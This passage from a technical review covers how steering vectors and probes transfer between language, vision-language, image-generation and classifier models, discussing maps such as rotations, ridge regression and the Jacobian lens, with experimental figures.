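and $H^\top W H$ is the steering matrix for the target.

Han and colleagues trained $W$ to make GPT-2 large less toxic, fitted each $H$ on 4,000 shared words, and transferred $W$ to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. Toxicity fell in all of them. To measure it, they scored 25 continuations of each prompt from 0 to 1 and averaged the highest score for each prompt. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.527 without steering, 0.307 with the transferred matrix and 0.296 with a matrix trained on the model itself. The transfer was less complete for GPT-2 medium, which scored 0.308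 with the transferred matrix and 0.215 with its own.

Han and colleagues had to cut the steering strength to a tenth of its usual value because stronger steering made the text unstable. They attribute the instability to an imprecise map, since the word vectors of two models are not exactly linearly related.

The formula $H^\top WH$ may also be part of the problem. If the two models give every word the same score, then $c^\top He'_v = c'^\top e'_v$, so $c' = H^\top c$. Hidden states then convert by the inverse transpose of $H$, for the same reason that steering vectors and probes need different rules. The right matrix would be $H^{-1}WH$, which equals $H^\top WH$ only if $H$ is a rotation. For example, if the source's output vectors are the same as the target's but three times as long, $H$ multiplies everything by three and $H^\top WH$ is nine times too strong.

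### Output vectors as a map for the middle layers

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used output vectors to transfer ordinary steering vectors. They sampled 100,000 tokens and fitted a matrix by least squares from the source model's output vectors to the target's, which required no text. They then applied the matrix to steering vectors from the middle of the source model. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so they must have used fewer there.

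A map fitted from words can work only if the two models arrange their tokens similarly. Lee and colleagues tested this by computing the cosines between the vectors of 20,000 tokens within each model, then correlating those cosines across models that share a tokenizer. The correlations were 0.69 to 0.89 among GPT-2 models and 0.75 to 0.99 among Llama 3 models. The correlation was 0.70 between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only 0.36 to 0.39 between the 27B model and the other two. It was 0.32 between GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo 7B, which share a tokenizer but were trained on different data.

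Input vectors, which a model uses to read tokens, would have been a poor choice. Their correlation between Llama 3 1B and 8B was 0.01, compared with 0.87 for output vectors. The 8B model learns separate vectors for input and output, while the 1B model uses one set for both.

Llama 3 8B was steered with vectors transferred from the 1B and 3B models on seven of the multiple-choice behaviours of Panickssery and colleagues, including sycophancy and refusal. As the steering strength varied, the transferred vectors followed the same trend as the 8B model's native vectors "in most cases". For AI coordination and myopic reward, however, there was little effect to transfer, because every vector, including the native one, left the probability of the answer matching the behaviour between about 49% and 53%.

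The Llama test is also easier than it looks because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning a larger Llama. The GPT-2 models are a better test in this respect. Lee and colleagues moved a toxicity vector between all four sizes and subtracted it while the models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. In most cases, a transferred vector lowered toxicity about as much as the native one. But they did not test a random direction as a control, and a strong enough push in any direction may lower toxicity by degrading the text.

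The words closest to a transferred steering vector show how it differs from the native one. For a vector against myopic reward in Llama 3 3B, the native version is near "wait", "hopes", "delay" and "future". The version transferred from the 8B model is near "Wait" and "waiting", but also near "two" and "three". The toxicity vector transferred from GPT-2 large to medium is near some insults, but also near "Redditor", dollar signs and a row of semicolons.

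The map has the same weakness as LM-Steer's. An output vector is used to read from the hidden state, like a probe, while a steering vector is added to it. If the real relation between two models stretches some directions, a map fitted on output vectors shrinks them instead, which distorts steering vectors. The successful transfers suggest that the distortion was tolerable in these families.

Lee and colleagues also wrote each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, and found that for most tokens the weights were nearly the same in two models of the same family. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) uses a similar idea to give a model a new vocabulary. For each token that only a donor model has, the method writes the donor's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few shared tokens, for instance 8 or 64. It then applies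 the same weights to the first model's own vectors for those shared tokens. The method requires shared tokens, but no matrix that maps one model's vectors to the other's.

### The Jacobian lens

It is not obvious why a map fitted at the output should work in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues point out that a vector added early is still part of the running sum at the end. But the vector also changes the outputs of later layers, which further changes the final state. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, accounts for these indirect effects.

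It starts from the score of token $t$. Up to a constant,

$$z_t = \frac{u_t^\top h_L}{\sigma(h_L)},$$

where $h_L$ is the final hidden state and $\sigma$ is its size, by which the model divides before scoring. The output vector $u_t$ here includes the other, linear parts of that last normalising step. Holding $\sigma$ fixed, one only needs to know how a push in the middle changes $u_t^\top h_L$.

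Now add a small push $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ in the text. The later layers are nonlinear, but for a small push the final state at position $p'$ changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\,\delta .$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each entry of the final state changes per unit of change in each entry of the earlier one. Call it $D_{p \to p'}$. A push can affect only its own position and later ones, so the method adds up the matrices for those positions. It then averages the total over many texts and starting positions:

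$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\big( D_{p \to p} + D_{p \to p+1} + D_{p \to p+2} + \cdots \big).$$

The average effect of the push on the token is then $u_t^\top J_\ell\,\delta$. Moving the matrix to the other side gives

$$u_t^\top J_\ell\,\delta = (J_\ell^\top u_t)^\top \delta = v_t^\top \delta , \qquad v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t .$$

A push of a given length has the largest dot product with $v_t$ when it points along $v_t$. So $v_t$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most raises the model's tendency to produce the token, at that position or later.

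Suppose a model has two dimensions, and its later layers add twice a push's first coordinate to its second. A push of $(1,0)$ arrives as $(1,2)$, and a push of $(0,1)$ arrives as $(0,1)$. If a word's output vector is $(0,1)$, its Jacobian lens vector is $(2,1)$. A push of one unit raises the word's score by 1 along the output vector and by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, along the lens vector. If the later layers passed every push on unchanged, $J_\ell$ would be the identity matrix and the two vectors would be the same.

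The lens can also help interpret a direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks the vocabulary by the dot product of each word's lens vector with the direction, and looks for a few words whose lens vectors add up to approximately that direction.

Unlike output vectors, lens vectors require running the model, but only on a small amount of text. Murphy and Brostow used 256 passages of 128 tokens each for most models, and lenses computed from each half of the data were nearly identical.

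They first checked that the vectors work within a single model. In 18 of 19 language models, adding a word's vector halfway through the layers made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached 52% at that depth but 98.7% when steered at a later layer.

They also compared how 23 models from five families arrange 1,456 words. Between families, the CKA of the lens vectors rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the plain output vectors. When they reset all the layers to random weights but kept the trained output vectors, the late-layer score was still 0.57. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the output vectors, and the trained layers add the rest.

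### A rotation fitted on 6,000 words

Murphy and Brostow tested transfer between 17 base models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families, in both directions, which gave 56 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fitted a Procrustes rotation on the lens vectors of 6,000 words. They then applied the rotation to the vectors of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with a word in the fit, and steered the target model with the rotated vectors.

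Nearly every transferred vector promoted its word. In late layers, the rotation made the intended word the most likely of 2,500 candidates at least 96.9% of the time on average in every size group. The rotation and ridge regression each raised the word's log-probability by 17.6, multiplying its probability by more than 40 million, while the native vector raised the log-probability by 17.3. The steering was very strong, with the added vector about as long as the typical distance between a hidden state and the average one.

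Success rates this high make it hard to distinguish a good map from a mediocre one. In the middle layers, the rotation scored higher than ridge regression, 95.5% to 91.7%, although ridge regression predicts the native vectors more accurately. Murphy and Brostow therefore also measured how each vector affects the other 2,499 words.

A vector toward "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Suppose the target's lens vectors for the three words are $(1,0,0)$, $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The native push, $(1,0,0)$, raises their scores by 1, 0.8 and 0. A badly transferred push, $(0.7,-0.5,0.5)$, has almost the same length and raises them by 0.7, 0.26 and 0.5. Its first component is large enough that "dog" still gains the most, so the transfer counts as a hit. But its other two components are wrong, so "carburetor" gains more than "puppy".

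Matching side effects is a much stricter test, because the changes in thousands of words have to rank in the right order. A raw comparison could still be misleading, since some words rise or fall under almost any strong steering. Murphy and Brostow remove this shared effect by subtracting each word's average change over all the steering vectors, and each steering vector's average change over all the words. They then correlate the ranks of the remaining changes with those for the native vector.

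| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after equalising spread | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ridge regression on plain output vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

Murphy and Brostow conclude from the first and third rows that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering. This figure is a ratio of two rank correlations, not a share of the steering effect, but the gap is clearly small. The later section on convergence covers why a rotation might do so well.

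The row for plain output vectors is not strictly comparable with the rows above it, because it compares a transferred output vector with the target's own output vector rather than its lens vector. However, the gap between output and lens vectors is much larger in early layers. Among five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in layers 20 to 33% of the way through the model, maps between output vectors scored 0.44 to 0.48 and maps between lens vectors scored 0.85 to 0.86. This matters for the method of Lee and colleagues, who steered Llama 3 8B between layers 10 and 15 of 32, because the earliest of these layers fall in the range where output vectors did badly.

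The correlations in the table compare the effects of two vectors in the same target model, so they measure how well the map finds the target's own direction for a word, not how similarly the two models behave. Steering each model with its own lens vector for a word produced side effects that correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51 between models from different families.

Other kinds of word vector transfer too. Murphy and Brostow also represented each word by its average hidden state at the end of text snippets that end with that word. Maps fitted on these vectors matched the side effects slightly better than maps fitted on lens vectors, at 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for ridge regression. So between language models, the gain comes from pairing words and the Jacobian is optional, though the Jacobian makes more difference when the target is a vision model.

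### Behaviours that have no word

The main experiments cover only a narrow set of concepts. Murphy and Brostow left out words of more than one token, names, function words and words of three letters or fewer. Nearly two thirds of the words they used to compare the models were nouns. A phrase has no output vector of its own, and neither does a habit such as flattering the user. The models were also base models, which had not been trained to follow or refuse requests.

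The lens is an approximation. It describes the average response to a small push across many texts, but the experiments used large pushes. Within a single model, the predicted and measured side effects had an average rank correlation of 0.70. Averaging across texts also gives a word like "bank" a single vector, whether the text is about rivers or money.

A smaller experiment goes beyond single words. Murphy and Brostow computed steering vectors for seven character traits as mean differences in four instruction-tuned models from different families. They transferred the vectors with a rotation fitted on the hidden states of 6,000 words, leaving out the trait names and related words. The transferred vectors moved every trait they could test in the same direction as the native vectors did, with 57% of the native effect on average (95% interval 38 to 78%). Armstrong and colleagues found a similar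 54% for refusal with maps fitted on ordinary questions. Because the fit included no examples of the traits, the map could not simply have reproduced the target model's own trait vectors.

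## Can a direction found in text steer a model that sees or draws?

A direction found in text can change what a model reports about a photograph or what it draws. The effect is strong if training has connected the model's images with words. In image classifiers trained without text, a transferred direction keeps only about a fifth of the native vector's effect.

Researchers use the term "cross-modal transfer" for quite different experiments. Some add a steering vector found in text to image tokens in the same model, or in a model fine-tuned from it, which requires no map. Others fit a map between two models that both process images and text. The most demanding experiments map a direction from a language model trained only on text into another kind of network.

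### Vectors from a text-only backbone

Most vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are built from an already trained language model, called the backbone. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network converts these to the backbone's width, and the backbone processes them in the same sequence as the question's tokens. Developers then train the combined model on images with text. Fine-tuning usually preserves the coordinate system of a model's activations, so a steering vector from the original language model may still work in the combined model.

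Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, first tried this with color. They took the direction for "red" from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and added it to the tokens of a yellow-orange image in PaliGemma2-10B, which is built on Gemma 2 9B. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer changed to orange and then to red.

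They then tried to make models more accurate. For spatial relations and counting, they collected sentences containing a word that expresses the concept. The steering vector was the mean difference in activations between those words and the other words in the same sentences. They also made vectors from probes and autoencoder features. They chose the layer and strength using 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a set of questions about images, and tested on 150 others.

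Accuracy on spatial relations rose by up to 7.3 percentage points, for example from 76.0% to 83.3% in PaliGemma2-3B. The largest gain in counting was 3.3 points. With 150 questions, these gains are 11 and 5 more correct answers. Each is also the best result from nine combinations of vector type and steered tokens tested in each model, so the gain in counting could easily be due to chance.

The results on five other datasets are more convincing, because Gan and colleagues kept the layer and steering strength from CV-Bench. Steering with mean differences raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points across three models, compared with 1.0 for the best of 30 prompts. More than half of that average comes from CLEVR, a counting test on which Idefics3-8B improved from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without steering, Idefics3 did better on a harder version of the test than on CLEVR, so something other than an inability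 to count may have held it back.

The evidence that the vectors improved the models' vision is weaker. With vectors computed as mean differences, steering only the text tokens raised accuracy on spatial relations by 7.3, 4.0 and 6.7 points in the three models, while steering only the image tokens changed it by 2.7, −0.7 and 3.3 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the model processes the question. A vector for object attributes also improved answers about spatial relations, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the concept. A comparison with random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to the concept.

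### One model that writes and draws

Some newer models generate text and images with the same weights. They split images into tokens, as they do with text, and generate tokens of both kinds one after another. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*.

They made two vectors for each of eight concepts, one from text and one from images, each using 100 pairs of examples. A text pair might be "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". For each image pair, an editing model changed the same picture in opposite directions. They averaged the hidden states over all of an image's tokens, took the mean difference between the two sides of the pairs, and added it to the tokens the model was generating.

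A language model then compared each steered output with the unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. Averaging its verdicts over a range of steering strengths gave a score from 0 to 1. The table shows the score of the vector from the other modality divided by the native vector's score, averaged over the three models and three ranges of layers.

| Concept | Text vector, steering images | Image vector, steering text |
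|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Color | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distance | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At the best of the three ranges of layers, text vectors recovered more than 80% of the native effect on images in all three models for every concept except left-right position. In the middle layers of UniAR, the average recovery was 84% for images and 74% for text.

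The ratios above 1 partly reflect weak native vectors. In the middle layers, image vectors scored 0.83 on images in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, so in those two models a text vector could score higher than the image vector and still score low. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language, while the other two models' image tokens are trained to reconstruct pixels. Zeng and colleagues suspect this is why transfer works best in UniAR.

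Left-right position was hard to steer even without transfer. Only image vectors applied to images in UniAR steered it with moderate success. The method is poorly suited to this concept because it averages over all image positions and then adds the same vector to each one.

Transfer may also depend on whether a model uses the same weights for language and images. According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li (2026) found that text vectors transferred well to image generation but that image vectors had little effect on text. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, a model with separate weights for generating language and images.

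Text and images can share a steering vector even if their hidden states are far apart. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, where the first marks whether the input is text or an image and the second represents mood. A happy sentence is at $(0,1)$ and a sad one at $(0,-1)$, while a happy image is at $(10,1)$ and a sad one at $(10,-1)$. The happy image is much closer to the sad image than to the happy sentence, but subtracting the sad state from the happy one gives $(0,2)$ for both text and images.

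UniAR's middle layers show a rougher version of this pattern. The average for happy images is over ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences, yet the text and image vectors for happiness have a cosine of 0.47. For size, distance and left-right position, however, the cosines are around zero. In Emu3.5, the cosines are close to zero for every concept except color, but the model's text vectors still steer images. Across all the models, concepts and layers, cosine and recovery had a rank correlation of only 0.38.

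Some vectors affected the other modality in ways their examples did not define. A vector for formal rather than colloquial English made UniAR draw more formal clothes and more luxurious, minimalist rooms. One for French rather than English sentences added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters. From images to text, a vector for low image resolution made the text shorter and made it mention things being "blurry". A vector for camera angle steered images cleanly but never changed the most likely next word in text. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the model connects styles of language with styles of image, as well as matching words to the objects they name.

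### Rotations between vision-language models

Moving a vector between two independently trained vision-language models requires a map. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted rotations between Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They fitted one set of rotations on 3,000 photographs of neutral faces and another on 3,000 general photographs from ImageNet. Neither fit used the vectors or labels for the six emotions they wanted to transfer: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

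They made each emotion vector from either faces or short stories. They subtracted the average over all six emotions from the average for that emotion, then removed the directions along which neutral examples vary most. They added the vector to the image tokens while the target model processed an image of a face and completed the words "They feel".

The table shows the average rise in the log-probability of the intended emotion. A rise of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and a rise of 3 by about 20. All vectors have the same length relative to the target's hidden states.

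| Source and target | Native face vector | Face vector, no map | Face vector, neutral-face map | Face vector, ImageNet map | Story vector, ImageNet map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL | 4.96 | 0.04 | 4.11 | 3.33 | 3.01 |
| Ministral-3 to InternVL3.5 | 2.19 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL to Ministral-3 | 1.29 | 0.06 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3.5 to Ministral-3 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
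| InternVL3.5 to Qwen3-VL | 4.96 | 4.83 | 4.46 | 3.89 | 3.21 |

In the four rows with Ministral-3, face vectors had almost no effect without a map. The ImageNet map recovered 52 to 67% of the native effect and the neutral-face map 69 to 89%. The other five emotions became less likely on average, and subtracting the vector reversed the pattern. Random rotations also had almost no effect.

The last row compares two related models. InternVL3.5 has a backbone based on Qwen3, and its vectors already work in Qwen3-VL without a map. Rotating them made them worse, since a correspondence estimated from 3,000 images is less accurate than the one the models already share. Fitting on so few images also leaves at least 1,097 of the 4,096 dimensions undetermined, so more images would probably help. For face vectors moved from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, the cosine with the native vector rose from 0.14 with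 100 ImageNet images to 0.47 with 3,000.

The story vectors transferred from text to images and from one model to another at the same time. In the pairs with Ministral-3, the mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target model's own story vectors. Yet with the ImageNet map, they steered nearly as well as the face vectors did.

Steering has diminishing returns, which is part of the explanation. In Qwen3-VL, a native face vector at a fifth of the usual strength already has a third of the usual effect. If only the part of a story vector along the native direction counted, a cosine of 0.29 would correspond to an effect of roughly 2, not 3, so other parts of the vector seem to help too. Qwen3-VL's own vectors also suggest that different directions can have similar effects. The cosine between its face and story vectors is about 0.25, but they raise the intended emotion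 by 4.96 and 4.77, respectively.

Xing and colleagues also rotated the vectors of all three models into shared coordinates and averaged them. They mapped the averages into Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which had contributed no emotion vectors, and again raised the intended emotion selectively. However, all the models in the study were trained on both images and text, so the results do not show whether vision and language would correspond without that joint training.

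### From a language model into image patches

Murphy and Brostow used language models as the source, three of which had never processed an image, and the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B as the target. The encoder divides a picture into 576 patches. It has no vocabulary, so a patch has no obvious direction for "elephant". The Jacobian lens finds one by measuring how a small change to the patch representations affects the model's tendency to answer "elephant".

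They fitted a rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on 12 kinds of object not among those words. To turn a dog into an elephant, they took a language model's vector for "elephant" minus its vector for "dog", rotated the difference, and added it to every patch of a dog photograph. At the tuned strength, Qwen3-VL named the new object in 87% of tests across four language models, compared with 99% when they used its own vector. The three text-only models averaged 91%, so the fourth, Gemma 3 12B, which was also trained on images, must have done worse. Training the source model on images was evidently not necessary.

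Applying the transferred vector to only one of two side-by-side dog photographs made Qwen3-VL report the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. The rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own vector and 90% when a real photograph of the new object replaced that half of the picture. A rotation fitted on shuffled words never worked.

The vector could have changed only the word the model used for the object, so Murphy and Brostow asked about the object's properties without naming it, such as whether it has wheels or can fly. On questions where the old and new objects call for different answers, the steered model gave the new object's answer 74% of the time. Writing the new object's name in the prompt produced that answer only 17 to 21% of the time, and shuffled or random vectors did so 9% of the time. The difference vector works best on the object it is meant to replace, but it also made the model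 name the new object in 38% of unrelated photographs and 26% of plain gray images.

Much of this transfer needs only rough knowledge of which words are related. Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur together. Rotated GloVe vectors succeeded 51% of the time. Lens vectors did better, at 74%, even when limited to GloVe's 300 dimensions.

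### Changing what an image generator draws

SDXL generates images from written prompts. Two text encoders convert the prompt to vectors, and a separate network uses these vectors to turn noise into an image. Murphy and Brostow steered five parts of the encoders' output. They fitted a map for each part, using nearly 7,000 words placed after "a photo of a".

In one example, a vector for "fish" minus "wardrobe" from Llama 3.1 8B made SDXL draw a fish when the prompt asked for a wardrobe. Across 60 pairs of objects and four text-only language models, the new object appeared in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors. An object counted as present if the image resembled it more than any of 39 other classes, so guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Random and shuffled controls succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Ridge regression reached 66%, and rotated GloVe vectors reached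 43%.

On another 229 classes, the rotation's success rate fell to 26%. The test is harder with so many classes to confuse, and ridge regression reached only 32%.

These results are weaker evidence about vision than they appear, because the language model's vector enters SDXL on the text side, before the network that draws. SDXL's own training already taught it to turn text representations into images, so this is closer to a transfer between two text models, one of which controls an image generator. A later section covers attempts to use such transfers to make image generators safer.

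### Image classifiers trained without text

Image classifiers provide a stricter test because their training includes no words. Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which are labeled only by number. The final layer has one output vector per class, and the Jacobian lens can trace each vector's effect back to the image patches, as it can for words in a language model.

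They fitted one rotation in each direction on nearly 600 class names and tested both on 120 others. They left names closely related to the test classes out of the fitting set, so that a rotation could not succeed merely because it had been fitted on a near-synonym. They tested every pairing of the 19 classifiers with 23 language models.

A vector's effect is how much it raises a class's score compared with the average of the others. Vectors from language models raised the intended class's score by 3.10 in the classifiers, compared with 13.5 for native vectors (23% of the native effect). Vectors from the classifiers raised the score of the class's name by 3.11 in the language models, compared with 15.7 for native vectors (20%). Transfer had a positive effect in all 437 pairings and in both directions, while rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect.

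These scores are logarithmic, so the percentages make the transferred vectors look more effective than they are. A rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the class by about 20, while a rise of 13.5 multiplies them by more than 700,000. About two thirds of the transferred effect also went to closely related classes. For example, a vector for one breed of dog would mostly raise the scores for dogs in general. The intended class gained more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

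Maps other than rotations also gave low figures. Ridge regression reached only 27% and 23%. Maps fitted on average hidden states did about as well when transferring vectors into the classifiers, at 26%, and better into the language models, at 44%, though each of these percentages is measured against a different, weaker native vector.

### Encoders without a semantic output

The Jacobian lens worked less well for image encoders that had not learned to produce labels or words. The DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders learn from images alone. Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to 14 of them and compared the resulting lens vectors with those of language models. They measured how many of a class's ten nearest neighbors each pair of models shared, adjusted so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match.

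The lens vectors scored 0.140. With random encoder weights and a refitted classifier, they scored 0.174, so the trained layers contributed nothing to the agreement. The encoders' hidden states scored 0.215, close to the 0.227 of the ordinary classifiers. The encoders therefore arrange objects somewhat as language models do, but the effects of their hidden states on a classifier attached later do not follow that arrangement.

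CLIP and SigLIP2 learn from captioned images, using one encoder for the images and another for the captions. The apparent agreement between their image encoders and language models came from the text encoder, which supplies the output vectors. Image encoders with random weights agreed with one another about as much as trained ones did. After Murphy and Brostow removed the text encoder's contribution, agreement with language models fell below the level found for the image encoders' hidden states.

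The reported results for both groups of encoders cover only how similar the lens vectors are, and include no steering attempts. A map fitted on hidden states might still transfer a steering vector that works.

Steering vectors can transfer to and from a model that learned without labels. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learned to predict hidden parts of videos, and Meta then trained a small attention-based classifier on top to recognise actions. Using a rotation fitted on other actions, vectors from V-JEPA 2 could steer video models trained with labels, and vectors from those models could steer V-JEPA 2. No language model was involved, but the result suggests that transfer depends on how the output is connected to the encoder, not only on how the encoder learned.

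### How much depends on paired images and text

Training on paired images and text probably accounts for most of the strong results in vision-language models. The Jacobian lens traces a word in Qwen3-VL's language model back to the image patches through connections that Qwen3-VL learned from such pairs. The rotation therefore only has to match the words of one language model with those of another, which already works well without images.

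A comparison of raw hidden states supports this account. Murphy and Brostow found no detectable similarity between how the language models arrange words and how Qwen3-VL's patch states arrange images with those words in their captions. The arrangement of the lens vectors was clearly similar to that of the language models. A rotation fitted on 512 captioned words succeeded in 80% of tests with lens vectors and 41% with average patch states. But cluttered photographs explain much of that gap. With clean pictures of single objects and another set of words, the success rates were 58% and 47%.

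The classifiers show that some correspondence exists without paired training, since neither side had learned to connect images with text. But the classifiers still depend partly on language. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English words, so the classifiers learned distinctions that English already makes. The experimenters also supplied nearly 600 matching names to fit each rotation.

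The drop to about 20% may have causes besides the missing text. Between language models, a rotated vector pushes toward the intended word about as strongly as the native vector does, but those rotations were fitted on 6,000 words. The smaller number of class names is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because 512 words were enough for a high success rate in Qwen3-VL. However, that test counted correct answers, which can hide a large loss in the strength of the push. Fitting a rotation between two language models on the same class names, and scoring it as the classifiers were scored, would show how much of the loss comes from crossing between vision and language.

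## Does a map that carries a detector also carry the power to steer?

A map that carries a detector carries only part of the power to steer. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using maps fitted on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target's above-chance performance. The transferred steering vectors, computed as mean differences, kept 44 to 93% of the native steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of this gap comes from how probes are scored and how the maps are fitted, but probably not all of it.

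### Reading and steering inside one model

Detection and steering call for different directions even within a single model. A probe has to separate texts with a concept from texts without it, so it should avoid directions along which hidden states vary a lot for other reasons. A steering vector doesn't have to separate texts, so it doesn't need to avoid those directions.

Suppose a model has two dimensions and the mean difference for a concept is $(2, 1)$. Among texts of the same class, hidden states have a standard deviation of 4 along the first dimension and 0.5 along the second. If the states are normally distributed, a probe along the mean difference scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it 67% of the time. This percentage is the AUROC, a standard measure for probes, and chance is 50%. The AUROC is low because the first dimension is noisy. Dividing each entry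 of the mean difference by the variance along that dimension gives $(2/16,\ 1/0.25) = (0.125,\ 4)$, which puts little weight on the first dimension and raises the AUROC to 93%. But if the behaviour depends on movement along the mean difference, a push along this better probe has less than half the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

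$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of hidden states within a class. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for variation within a class, as in the example, and a very large $\lambda$ recovers the mean difference. $\lambda$ is expressed in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within a class, so that the same setting is comparable across models.

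For truthfulness, they used questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive versus negative words after the opening of a Yelp review. They compared all directions at steering strengths that had the same side effect on neutral sentences.

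In all three models and for both concepts, probing worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

The simple account in the example explains much of this. Directions at the probe end have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and they can be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly within the side-effect budget. The difference between detecting and steering is clearest in Gemma, where the mean differences for truthfulness and sentiment both steer the model but are nearly useless as probes, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63.

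The separation held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference for truthfulness did not steer at all. The best steering direction is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56%, but when the probe and the steering experiment used the same texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

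The mean difference does not always steer better, either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The mean difference separated the cases best but steered poorly, causing refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, steered well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes errors on medical questions that a probe can detect but a fixed steering vector does not correct. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task even though the model's output layer cannot decode the task's answer from the hidden state. How well a direction detects something is therefore a poor guide to how well it steers, and vice versa.

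### What each role keeps after transfer

For the transfer experiments, Sadeghi and Becker took the best probe setting in the target model and used the same multiple of $\tau$ in the source. For steering, they used the mean difference. The table shows the percentage of the native direction's performance that each transferred direction kept. For probes, performance is measured as AUROC minus 0.5, so a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.90 keeps 85% of the performance of a native probe with 0.97.

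| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering | "Unknown", probe | "Unknown", steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 | 92 | 40 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 | 92 | 57 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 | 89 | 30 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 | 91 | 40 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 | 95 | 32 |
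| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 | 96 | 79 |

Probes transferred about equally well for every model pair and concept, while the success of steering varied with both. Sentiment from Llama to Qwen was the only case where steering kept more of its original performance than the probe did.

Sadeghi and Becker decided before the experiment to call a retained share of at least 80% strong and one below 50% weak. By that rule, the probe transfers and steering does not in only one case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma. Both transfer in two sentiment pairs. The other nine of the twelve results for truthfulness and sentiment are inconclusive, because steering retained between 50 and 80%. The twelve results come from three models, so a peculiarity of one model can affect many of them. They therefore describe the gap as a tendency.

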